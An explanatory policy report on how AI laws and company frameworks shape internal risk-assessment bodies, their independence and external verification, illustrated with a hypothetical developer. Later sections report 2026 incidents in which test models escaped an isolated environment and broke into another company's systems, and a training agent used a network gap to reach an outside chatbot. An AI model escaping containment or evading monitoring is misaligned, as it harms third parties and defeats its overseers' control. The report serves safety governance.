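# Risk assessment bodies inside AI companies: independence, outside experts and external verification under AI laws

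## Why AI laws ask developers to assess their own risks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since 2024, the European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring these companies to look for ways their own models could cause very large harm. A bill in the US Congress would create a similar duty nationwide. In each case, the company itself makes the first assessment, and the people inside the company who carry out or approve that work make up its assessment body. Legislators can let the company decide the make-up of that body, or they can regulate who sits on it, how independent it is from the teams that build and sell the models, which outside experts take part and who checks the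 result.

The American laws share a definition of catastrophic risk that comes from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's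 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word. The EU uses the term systemic risk. Its voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the EU's AI Act also covers weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and adds harmful manipulation.

### Why the first assessment falls to the developer

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, has finished training a model, Larkfield 5, and plans to sell access to it in six weeks. Someone has to find out whether the model could help a malicious user make a dangerous pathogen. The model exists only on Larkfield's servers, and Larkfield's staff know what went into the training data, how earlier versions behaved and which safeguards they added late. An outside tester would have to ask for all of this. Under the Code of Practice, evaluators may need the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to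 an answer), its written reasoning, a version with minimal safeguards, information about the training data and earlier test results. The Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access, which is most of Larkfield's six weeks.

A model can also pose risks before anyone outside the company has seen it. Larkfield's engineers may already be using Larkfield 5 to write code for its successor. The three state laws cover the risks of such internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. An agency that waited until launch to assess the model would miss this period.

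Another reason is developers' expertise. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators listed the chance to "leverage industry expertise" among the benefits of a transparent system, and noted that companies already research the effects of their own technology. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make the largest developers hire a government-licensed verifier, but that duty could not begin until a year after the government had licensed one with the capacity to take the work. This delay suggests doubt that enough qualified people work outside the companies.

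Legislators have also left the choice of tests to the people who run them because tests go out of date quickly. A particular biology test written into a statute would probably be out of date before the first court case. SB 53 contains no tests, and California's Department of Technology must consider every year whether even the law's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", which date more slowly than tests, still describe the right models and companies. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a Commerce Department official would review the rules for developers' risk frameworks at least once a year, and would revoke a verifier's licence if new technology had made its methods obsolete.

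Politics also mattered, at least in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill than SB 53, in 2024 and then convened a working group, whose report appeared in June 2025. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 calls it much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". By then, the major developers had been publishing voluntary safety frameworks for some time. Legislators found that not all of these developers reported consistently or sufficiently, and made the existing practice a legal duty. California therefore relied on self-assessment partly because companies already did it and partly because the governor would sign a bill that took this approach.

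Access, knowledge and staff are good reasons for Larkfield's people to run the tests and gather the evidence, but much weaker reasons for Larkfield alone to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision is about how much danger other people should bear, and knowing the training data doesn't give anyone special authority to make it.

### What the developer gains from a favourable finding

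Suppose Larkfield's own rules let a model go on sale as planned unless it scores above 60% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems. If it does, Larkfield must build extra safeguards, which will take two months. The model scores 57% on the first run. The testers could stop there, or they could spend two more weeks giving the model better instructions and software tools, as a determined criminal would, and perhaps see it reach 64%. A competent person could defend either choice, but stopping keeps the launch date, pleases the sales team and protects the value of shares that the testers may hold.

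The pressure works through a series of reasonable-looking choices about which tests to run, how hard to push the model, where to set the risk threshold and how to read a borderline score. Each choice can slightly favour release, and the effects add up even though nobody in this story has lied. The harm from a mistake falls mostly on people outside the company. The statute defines a catastrophe as dozens of deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, and the victims need not be Larkfield's customers.

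Larkfield does have reasons to want an honest assessment. Its own staff work with the model every day, and a disaster traced to Larkfield 5 could put the company out of business. These reasons are strongest when a failure would be likely, quick and easy to trace. They are weaker when the harm is improbable, because the company benefits from a favourable finding immediately and may never discover that it was wrong. These laws mostly cover improbable harms, so the assessors' independence matters more here than it would for, say, a model's tendency to get dates wrong.

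### Evaluation, assessment, audit, verification and assurance

Writers on AI policy often use these words interchangeably, and a good deal of confusion follows.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Larkfield might give forty volunteers a laboratory planning task, letting half use Larkfield 5 and restricting the others to a search engine. The comparison group matters legally as well as scientifically, because the state definitions exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. The result of the evaluation is a measurement of how much better, if at all, the group with the model did.

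A risk assessment is the overall judgement of what harm the model could cause, how likely that harm is and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The evaluation is one input, but Larkfield must also estimate how many people would attempt such a thing, whether they could get past its safeguards and what would happen if they succeeded. Even if the volunteers' trial were flawless, the assessment could still be wrong, for instance because Larkfield assumed that no one would steal the model.

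An audit compares evidence with stated criteria, so its findings depend on those criteria. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether Larkfield obeyed the law or followed its own frontier AI framework, the written rules by which it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. If the framework requires three weeks of testing and the logs show nine days, the auditor reports a deviation. If the logs show three weeks, the auditor reports no deviation, even if a line at 60% is far too lenient. A reviewer would consider the line in an adequacy assessment, which judges whether the framework and safeguards reduce the risk enough. Some companies also have an internal audit unit, whose staff check whether risk management works and report to the board instead of to management.

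External verification is the broader term for any check by an outside party on what a developer says about its risks and conduct. It includes compliance audits by outside firms and adequacy assessments by licensed verifiers, as well as smaller checks, such as a university laboratory repeating the troubleshooting test to see whether it also gets 57%.

Such work produces assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim given by someone who has examined the evidence for it. A reviewer who has read only Larkfield's summary can give a little assurance, and one who has rerun the tests and interviewed the testers can give more.

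The statutes do not follow this vocabulary. In SB 53, an "assessment" of catastrophic risk is normally the developer's own work. The FRONTIER Act bill formally defines "assessment" as the outside verifier's review of adequacy, but in its section on public reports the word also refers to the developer's work.

### What developers must disclose in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the clearest examples of regulation by self-assessment and disclosure. Both apply to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The main duties in both laws apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

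A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must cover how the company sets the capability thresholds that signal a possible catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, what safeguards follow, and how it reviews all this before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. It must also cover the use of third parties, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), incident response, internal governance, the risks of internal use, the use of recognised standards, and how the company updates the framework. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

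When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report no later than the release. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. It also summarises the catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far third-party evaluators took part and any other steps taken under the framework. A smaller frontier developer publishes only the basic facts. Companies may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the originals for five years.

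Other information goes to the state and stays confidential. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. In California, the developer may set a different schedule itself and notify the Office of Emergency Services, but in New York a new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone. The deadline is 15 days from discovery in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if lives are in imminent danger.

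New York's law is somewhat stricter in other ways. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which names its owners and contact persons. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California caps them at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

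Under these duties, the public would get a summary of Larkfield 5's pathogen assessment on launch day and a published rule to compare it with. This is useful because if Larkfield promised in its framework to delay launch above 60% and then launched at 64%, the state attorney general could sue. But neither statute prescribes a test, a threshold or a maximum level of risk. Larkfield could truthfully report that no third party took part. It could also raise its threshold to 70% and publish a reason within 30 days. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception is fair to honest staff, but it also makes the ban much easier to apply to a lie about the 57% figure than to the decision to stop testing at that point.

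### The laws, the code and the bill

The law firm Cooley describes the Illinois Act as a move away from "self-reported compliance", because large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start on 1 January 2028. Cooley gives only the later date. New York's law also went through two stages, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

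Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate the risks. Following the voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety and security chapter. Meta has not, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

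The FRONTIER Act has no legal force. Its sponsors introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It was referred to two House committees that day, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

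| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Does it regulate the assessment body, outside experts or external verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Enacted law; applies since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | None of them directly |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary code, in use since August 2025 | Developers that sign it | The assessment body and outside experts |
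| California SB 53 | Enacted law; in force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers (above 10²⁶ operations); main duties above $500 million annual revenue | None directly; developers disclose their own arrangements |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | None directly; developers disclose their own arrangements |
| Illinois SB 315 (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | Enacted law; takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds as California | External verification |
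| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill; in House committees since 23 July 2026 | Frontier developers (above 10²⁶ operations); further duties for "large" and "very large" ones, by revenue and AI spending | External verification |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Enacted law; in force since 22 January 2026 | Developers of AI systems above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria set by decree | None in detail; developers must run a risk-management system and report to the ministry |

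The same company can have different duties under different laws because their thresholds differ. Suppose a company called Larkfield has $200 million in annual revenue, has spent $3 billion on AI development over three years, and used slightly more than 10²⁶ operations to train its model. In California, New York and Illinois, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it would not need a framework or a published risk assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, it would count as large, since that tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, and it would need both a framework and a yearly compliance audit. It would not need a licensed verifier, which the bill requires only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over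 the same period. If Larkfield sold the model in the EU, Article 55 would normally apply regardless of the company's revenue.

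## The assessment body: duties, members and powers

Someone at Larkfield has to answer the pathogen question, and a law can shape that job by specifying the assessment body's task, members, place in the company and resources, and the effect of its findings.

A risk assessment body's task may be to run tests, judge the overall risk or approve the release, and a body that runs tests may have no mandate to judge the risk or approve the release. Rules on members can require particular expertise or a seat for an outsider. The body's place in the company depends on who appoints and dismisses its head and who reads its reports. Its resources are staff, money, computing power and access to the model. Its findings may be advice that management can ignore, advice that management must answer in writing, or a veto. Larkfield could hire leading biosecurity experts and still sell the model over their objections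 if its rules only entitle them to advise.

The assessment body must give someone an answer about a particular model before the company acts. This distinguishes it from other groups in an AI company that can look similar from outside. A safety research team studies how to make models safer or easier to test. It may have invented the troubleshooting test, but it has no duty to reach a conclusion about Larkfield 5 by a certain date. An ethics board usually considers broader questions, such as whether Larkfield should sell to armies, and its members may never see a test result. A legal compliance office checks that the company files the right reports on time, and it could truthfully confirm that Larkfield's transparency report was complete even if the model was dangerous. The same people often belong to more than one of these groups.

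### The four roles in the EU Code

Measure 8.1 of the EU Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories spread these roles over five levels: the supervisory side of the company's management body, its executive side, the operational teams, any internal assurance providers, and any external ones. A management body is the organ that national law puts in charge of a company. Its executive side sets strategy and runs the day-to-day business, while its supervisory side oversees the executives. Some countries give these functions to two separate boards and others combine them in one, and the Code allows for both.

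The Code provides a safe harbour: a signatory that meets four conditions, one for each role, is presumed to have complied with the measure. A signatory may instead divide the roles to suit its own structure, but it then has to show that its arrangement makes responsibilities just as clear.

To meet the condition on oversight, the company must give a specific committee of its supervisory side, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more "suitable independent bodies", such as councils, the job of overseeing how it assesses and limits systemic risk. Their members review the company's work, question it and press for answers, but they do not run tests.

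The executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, own those risks. They manage them, lead the response to serious incidents, and delegate narrower responsibilities to the managers of particular research areas or products. Despite the apparent conflict of interest, there is a good reason for this arrangement. Only the head of research can change a training run, and if another person were wholly responsible for safety, the head of research could treat a dangerous result as someone else's problem.

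At least one other member of the executive side, such as a chief risk officer, is responsible for support and monitoring. This includes conducting the risk assessments, so in most companies that follow the scheme, this person heads the assessment body. They must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk.

Assurance means telling the supervisory side whether the whole arrangement is adequate. A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or suitable sub-committee does this, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent and, "as appropriate", by outside assurance.

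The Code sets lighter requirements for small and medium-sized companies and for the slightly larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps. In these companies, one supervisory board member can take charge of oversight, and the supervisory board's periodic review can replace the audit function. One executive must still support and monitor the process, but that person may also work in research or product development. The same person at a small developer could therefore both build a very capable model and assess it.

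The Code gives none of the four roles a veto. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must determine whether the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. A finding of unacceptable risk should therefore stop a release, but the Code does not specify whose finding prevails when the chief risk officer and the chief executive disagree. A framework or model report counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, and those procedures could give either officer the final decision.

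### Where the scheme comes from

The Code's roles come from the three lines model, which banks use widely. The Institute of Internal Auditors set it out in 2013 as "three lines of defence" and revised it in 2020. The first line is the managers who run the business and are responsible for its risks, such as a bank's heads of lending. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who set limits, advise those managers and challenge their judgement. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two. It reports to the board, so a head of lending who dislikes its findings cannot suppress them.

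The Code closely matches bank practice except in who assesses the risks. In a bank, the lending department normally assesses its own risks and the specialists then challenge the result. Under the Code, the executive who supports and monitors the process also conducts the risk assessments. This is an improvement because it takes the assessment away from the people with the most to gain from a favourable answer. However, the specialists can no longer provide an independent check, because they would be reviewing their own work. Any real challenge has to come from internal audit, the supervisory committee or an outsider.

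In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines model had failed to prevent breakdowns of control in banks, partly because banks blurred the distinctions between the lines and partly because the staff who brought in revenue had more status than those who checked them. AI companies could easily repeat this. Even with a senior title, a vice president for safety will lose most arguments with a research chief whom staff credit with the company's commercial success.

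### Staff, computing power and time

Measure 8.2 deals with part of this problem by requiring management bodies to oversee the resources, including staff, money, information and computing power, given to everyone with a role in managing systemic risk. Computing power is on the list because tests need the same scarce chips as training and sales. If the assessors have to ask the head of research for chips, the head of research can limit the assessment without questioning its findings.

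Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires teams that run model evaluations to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular danger. It gives examples of suitable qualifications: a relevant doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a relevant field. In a new field, equivalent experience is enough. These qualifications are examples rather than requirements, so Larkfield can hire a gifted tester who has none of them, provided the team as a whole has the knowledge it needs.

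The teams also need enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them. They need engineers who can find software bugs, because many faults make a model look safer than it is. If Larkfield 5 refuses half the laboratory questions, or a broken tool cuts its answers short, its score drops even though its knowledge of pathogens hasn't changed.

The Code gives twenty business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, which covers designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. Larkfield's six weeks contain thirty business days. If the testers use twenty of them, score the model at 57% and then ask for two more weeks to try better instructions and tools, they will finish on the planned launch day. That leaves no time to weigh the results against the safeguards or put the matter before a committee. A company that announces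 a launch date before the assessment is finished has therefore already made part of the risk decision. Larkfield has to either start testing earlier versions during training, for which the Code provides lighter evaluations at set points in development, or accept that the launch date may move.

### Larkfield's posts in the Code's scheme

Suppose Larkfield has 1,000 employees. That is too many for the concessions to smaller firms, since the EU's definitions stop below 250 employees for small and medium-sized companies and below 750 for small mid-caps. The company could fill the roles like this:

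| Role in the Code | Larkfield's post | Work on Larkfield 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Risk committee of three non-executive directors | Questions the assessment and the executives who dispute it |
| Ownership | Head of research and head of product, with the managers under them | Build the safeguards and deal with incidents |
| Support and monitoring | Vice president for the safety framework, with 25 staff | Conducts the risk assessment and tracks whether safeguards work |
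| Assurance | Head of internal audit, with three staff | Reports to the risk committee on whether the process is adequate |

The chief executive cannot do the monitoring because they are ultimately responsible for research and product development. The vice president can, but only with a seat on the executive side of the management body, so giving the title to someone three levels down would not be enough. The general counsel would need a lot of technical help to tell a sound biology test from a weak one, though they might seem a neutral choice because they have no product to sell.

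The eight people who run the biology tests are the most awkward case. They have always worked in the research department, close to the engineers who know the model. The Code requires a separate executive to conduct the risk assessment, but Appendix 3.4 does not specify which department the test teams belong to. Larkfield could leave the eight where they are and send their results to the vice president. The head of research would still decide their pay and promotion, and whether they get another two weeks when the score stands at 57%. If they moved, they would lose some everyday knowledge of the model, but the move is probably worth it because the vice president can judge the risk only as well as the test results allow.

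Suppose the model scores 64% after the extra fortnight. The head of product argues that a new filter on biology questions makes the model safe enough. The vice president disagrees, and the chief executive sides with the head of product. Although Larkfield has filled every post in the table, the outcome depends on who makes the final decision under its own framework. If the chief executive decides, the vice president can record an objection and take it to the risk committee, but if the vice president decides, the launch is delayed.

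### Laws that ask for governance and laws that describe a committee

The disclosure laws in California and New York require large developers only to describe their "internal governance practices" for carrying out their frameworks. Neither law requires a committee, a risk officer or a separation of roles.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, shows how the wording of the rules affects what a company discloses. The document serves both as OpenAI's framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In the part on responsibility, OpenAI states that it maintains governance structures designed to meet the law and carry out the framework's processes, which hardly goes beyond the statute's own words. For California, it names a responsible company, OpenAI OpCo LLC. For the EU, where the text is more specific, it also names an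 overseer, the board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited.

Even for the EU, that part of the public summary does not identify who owns the risks, who monitors them or who provides assurance. It refers readers to an appendix of another OpenAI document for how the company decides on deployment. The Irish board is also an odd place for oversight, because although its directors may well be able to keep a model off the European market, it is hard to see how they could halt a training run in the United States.

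Article 28 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, as promulgated in January 2025, allows but does not require AI businesses and research institutions to set up a private ethics committee. The committee checks whether the organisation follows national ethics principles, looks into safety and human rights, supervises research and trains staff. The organisation decides how the committee is made up and run, but the members cannot all be of one sex, and they must include someone able to judge social and ethical questions and someone from outside the organisation. Larkfield could set up such a committee, but the article gives the committee no power over a release.

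China's general measures for the ethical review of science and technology, in force since December 2023, go much further. An organisation whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive matters must set up a review committee of at least seven people, including experts in the technology and in fields such as ethics or law, people of both sexes and people from outside the organisation. The committee can approve a project, send it back for changes or refuse it. Some projects on an official list also need a second review by experts whom a government authority convenes, and members of the organisation's own committee cannot take part. The list includes algorithms able to mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where health or safety is at stake. In August 2025 China's industry ministry consulted on separate measures for AI with the same basic design.

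These Chinese rules let the committee make decisions that bind the project, a power the roles in the EU Code lack. But the committee reviews research ethics in general, and seven people who are good at judging consent forms or the fairness of an algorithm may have little to contribute on whether Larkfield 5 helps an amateur grow a pathogen. The list also reflects the state's concern about public opinion as much as concern about catastrophe.

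As introduced in the Senate in 2023, Brazil's Bill 2338 required a professional or team with the necessary technical, scientific and legal knowledge, and with "functional independence", to carry out the impact assessment of a high-risk AI system. Functional independence normally means that nobody can instruct the assessors on what to find, even if the company employs them. The bill also let the regulator decide when the assessors had to come from outside the company. Because it prescribed no committee, it suited companies of very different sizes. It protected the assessors' findings, but those findings had no effect on whether the company could release the system. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024.

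### What the leading developers have

Most safety policies published by AI companies include some system of accountability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists internal and external oversight among the elements these policies share. The policies differ considerably in who makes the decisions.

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, which created a Preparedness team to work on catastrophic risks and a Safety Advisory Group drawn from several parts of the company. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The advisory group is an assessment body made up of OpenAI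 leaders, so it has expertise and influence, but it cannot stop a release by itself.

The board committee has more power. After a 90-day review of its safety processes, OpenAI gave the committee, together with the full board, the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, The Decoder reported. According to Ground News' *Who is Zico Kolter?* (2025), agreements with the states of California and Delaware confirm this authority. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Senior managers brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, so it depends heavily on what they choose to tell it.

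The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which sits below the board, at the end of July 2026 and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin noted that in both accounts the work is divided among senior staff, and that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge.

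The two descriptions could fit quite different bodies. Specialists spread across teams may be closer to the models and notice problems sooner, but they can miss a danger that involves both cyber and biology because it lies partly outside each specialist's field. Having them all report to Jain should help with that. Whether the team kept its name would matter much less under the Code than whether the head of safety sits on the executive side of the management body and has no responsibility for research or products.

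Anthropic relies more on a named person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post created by its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on catastrophic risk. Under the October 2024 version, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards were good enough. They kept the board informed, and the officer also handled staff reports of possible breaches. The February 2026 version added regular reports in which the company explains its assessment of the overall risk from its models. Naming an officer has the advantage that everyone knows who signed off. But in 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and under the Code an executive responsible for research cannot also monitor its risks. A company in that position would have to give the monitoring role to somebody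 else to stay within the safe harbour.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that has reached a critical level of capability becomes generally available only after the appropriate governance body has found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The framework mentions several bodies that may review the company's plans, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. A council is harder for one executive to pressure than an individual decision-maker, but it is also harder to hold to account, particularly when outsiders cannot tell in advance which council will decide.

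### OpenAI's pauses and new rules in 2026

OpenAI changed its arrangements after several failures, most of them before any public release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, staff were trying out a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had learned, and then restored limited access. An assessment body that had approved internal use would have needed the power to reopen its decision.

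The same month, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced a slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes it to this incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyber capability. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest model for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that it also moved resources to safety work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The finding had a fixed consequence because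 the framework had tied the rating to safeguards before anyone knew which model would receive it.

A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that an AI agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Stopping the job then took two and a half hours, which was most of the delay. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone still has to give the order. A committee that meets weekly cannot respond quickly enough, so the staff on duty need standing authority to halt a run and explain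 their decision afterwards.

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for the training stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and describes full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, sets out the procedure. Once the training team has written its case, a colleague writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the argument, with a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors are to have enough access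 to check them. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run stops automatically.

In the Code's terms, the research chief and probably the chief scientist own the risk, and the head of safety monitors it. Under a majority vote, the owners could outvote the head of safety. Individual vetoes prevent that, and giving the owners vetoes too does no harm, since an extra veto can only stop a run. On paper, the veto is a stronger power than any in Measure 8.1, but it comes from OpenAI's own guidelines, which the company was still putting into practice when it published them and expected to revise.

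The reforms continued on 18 November with OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and the board committee oversees them. For a company like Larkfield, the review before internal deployment would be the most valuable part. The first formal decision would come before the engineers start using the model to write code for its successor, rather than six weeks later, when the sales team is waiting.

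The pauses show that OpenAI's management can stop work when it wants to. They are weaker evidence that the head of safety could stop work when the rest of management wants to carry on, which is what the vetoes are for. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the August effort looked genuine but said its strength and duration would depend on market pressure. The same article reports a run of departures from OpenAI's safety teams, and vetoes are of little use if the people who understand the evidence have left.

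### How much structure a law should prescribe

The case for letting companies design their own assessment bodies rests largely on how fast their work changes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now considers its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. A legislature that wrote that year's best company practice into law would probably have required a committee suited to approving public releases. The failures of 2026 came during training, testing and internal use, so the committee might have had no say over any of them. Companies can also adopt a prescribed structure in form only, for example by appointing a chief risk officer and then ignoring the officer's advice.

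Companies have not generally built what the Code describes on their own initiative. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard well beyond current industry practice. A company is also free to dismantle whatever it sets up voluntarily. Outsiders learned of the changes to OpenAI's Preparedness team from a newspaper and could not establish whether the team still existed. A developer subject only to California's law could reorganise its assessors in the same way, as long as it kept to its published framework or published a revised one.

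The Code's safe harbour is a sensible compromise between these positions, because it describes one good structure and lets a company defend another. It would be stronger if it said less about which committee has oversight and more about what happens in a disagreement. Three rules matter most for Larkfield 5. One senior person with no research or product job signs the assessment and can take it straight to the directors. Anyone who overrules that person does so by name and in writing, and the regulator gets a copy. The company tells the regulator before it moves, merges or abolishes the post. Larkfield could comply whether it preferred councils, officers or a single team. The head of product could still argue that the filter was good enough, but would have to do so in writing.

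## Independence from the teams that build and sell the models

Independence means freedom from ties and pressures that would push an assessor towards a particular finding. Separating the safety role from research and product jobs removes only some of these. Larkfield's vice president for the safety framework has no research or product job, as the Code requires, but might still earn a bonus for an on-time launch, depend on the head of research for chips, and serve only as long as the chief executive approves.

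Independence describes an assessor's position, while objectivity describes their judgement. A tester with a large shareholding in the company may still assess the evidence carefully, and one with no stake may be careless. Laws regulate independence because inspectors can check it, for example by reading an employment contract, but can't directly observe how someone reaches a judgement. Expertise is a separate quality that often conflicts with independence, since the people who know Larkfield 5 best are those who built it.

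Assessors do not have to be outsiders to be independent. A well-protected employee may have less to fear from an unwelcome finding than an external consultancy that earns most of its income from Larkfield. The European Commission's text of the Code defines an "independent external" party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. No employee could meet that definition, so independence inside a company is always a matter of degree.

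### Seven parts that an inspector could check

Risk management standards call for independent review but give little guidance on how to achieve it, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). An inspector judging Larkfield's arrangements could look at the reporting line, separation of duties, appointment and removal, pay and equity, budget and computing power, access to information, and authority to delay or escalate.

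The reporting line determines who reads a finding first and whether they can change it before the directors see it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the published frameworks of 12 AI companies, quotes Amazon's rule for results above a critical threshold. The testers' report goes to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice president needs to know quickly when a model fails, but the testers would be more independent if the directors received the same report at the same time. Separation of duties means that assessors don't build or sell what they assess. According to the same paper, Cohere's chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, whom the Code would normally bar from the monitoring role.

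Rules on appointment and removal matter because a manager who can dismiss assessors can usually influence them without giving instructions. Incentives influence assessors less visibly, through bonuses tied to launches, promotions that the head of research decides, and shares that gain value when a model goes on sale. An inspector should therefore ask to see the bonus scheme as well as the organisation chart.

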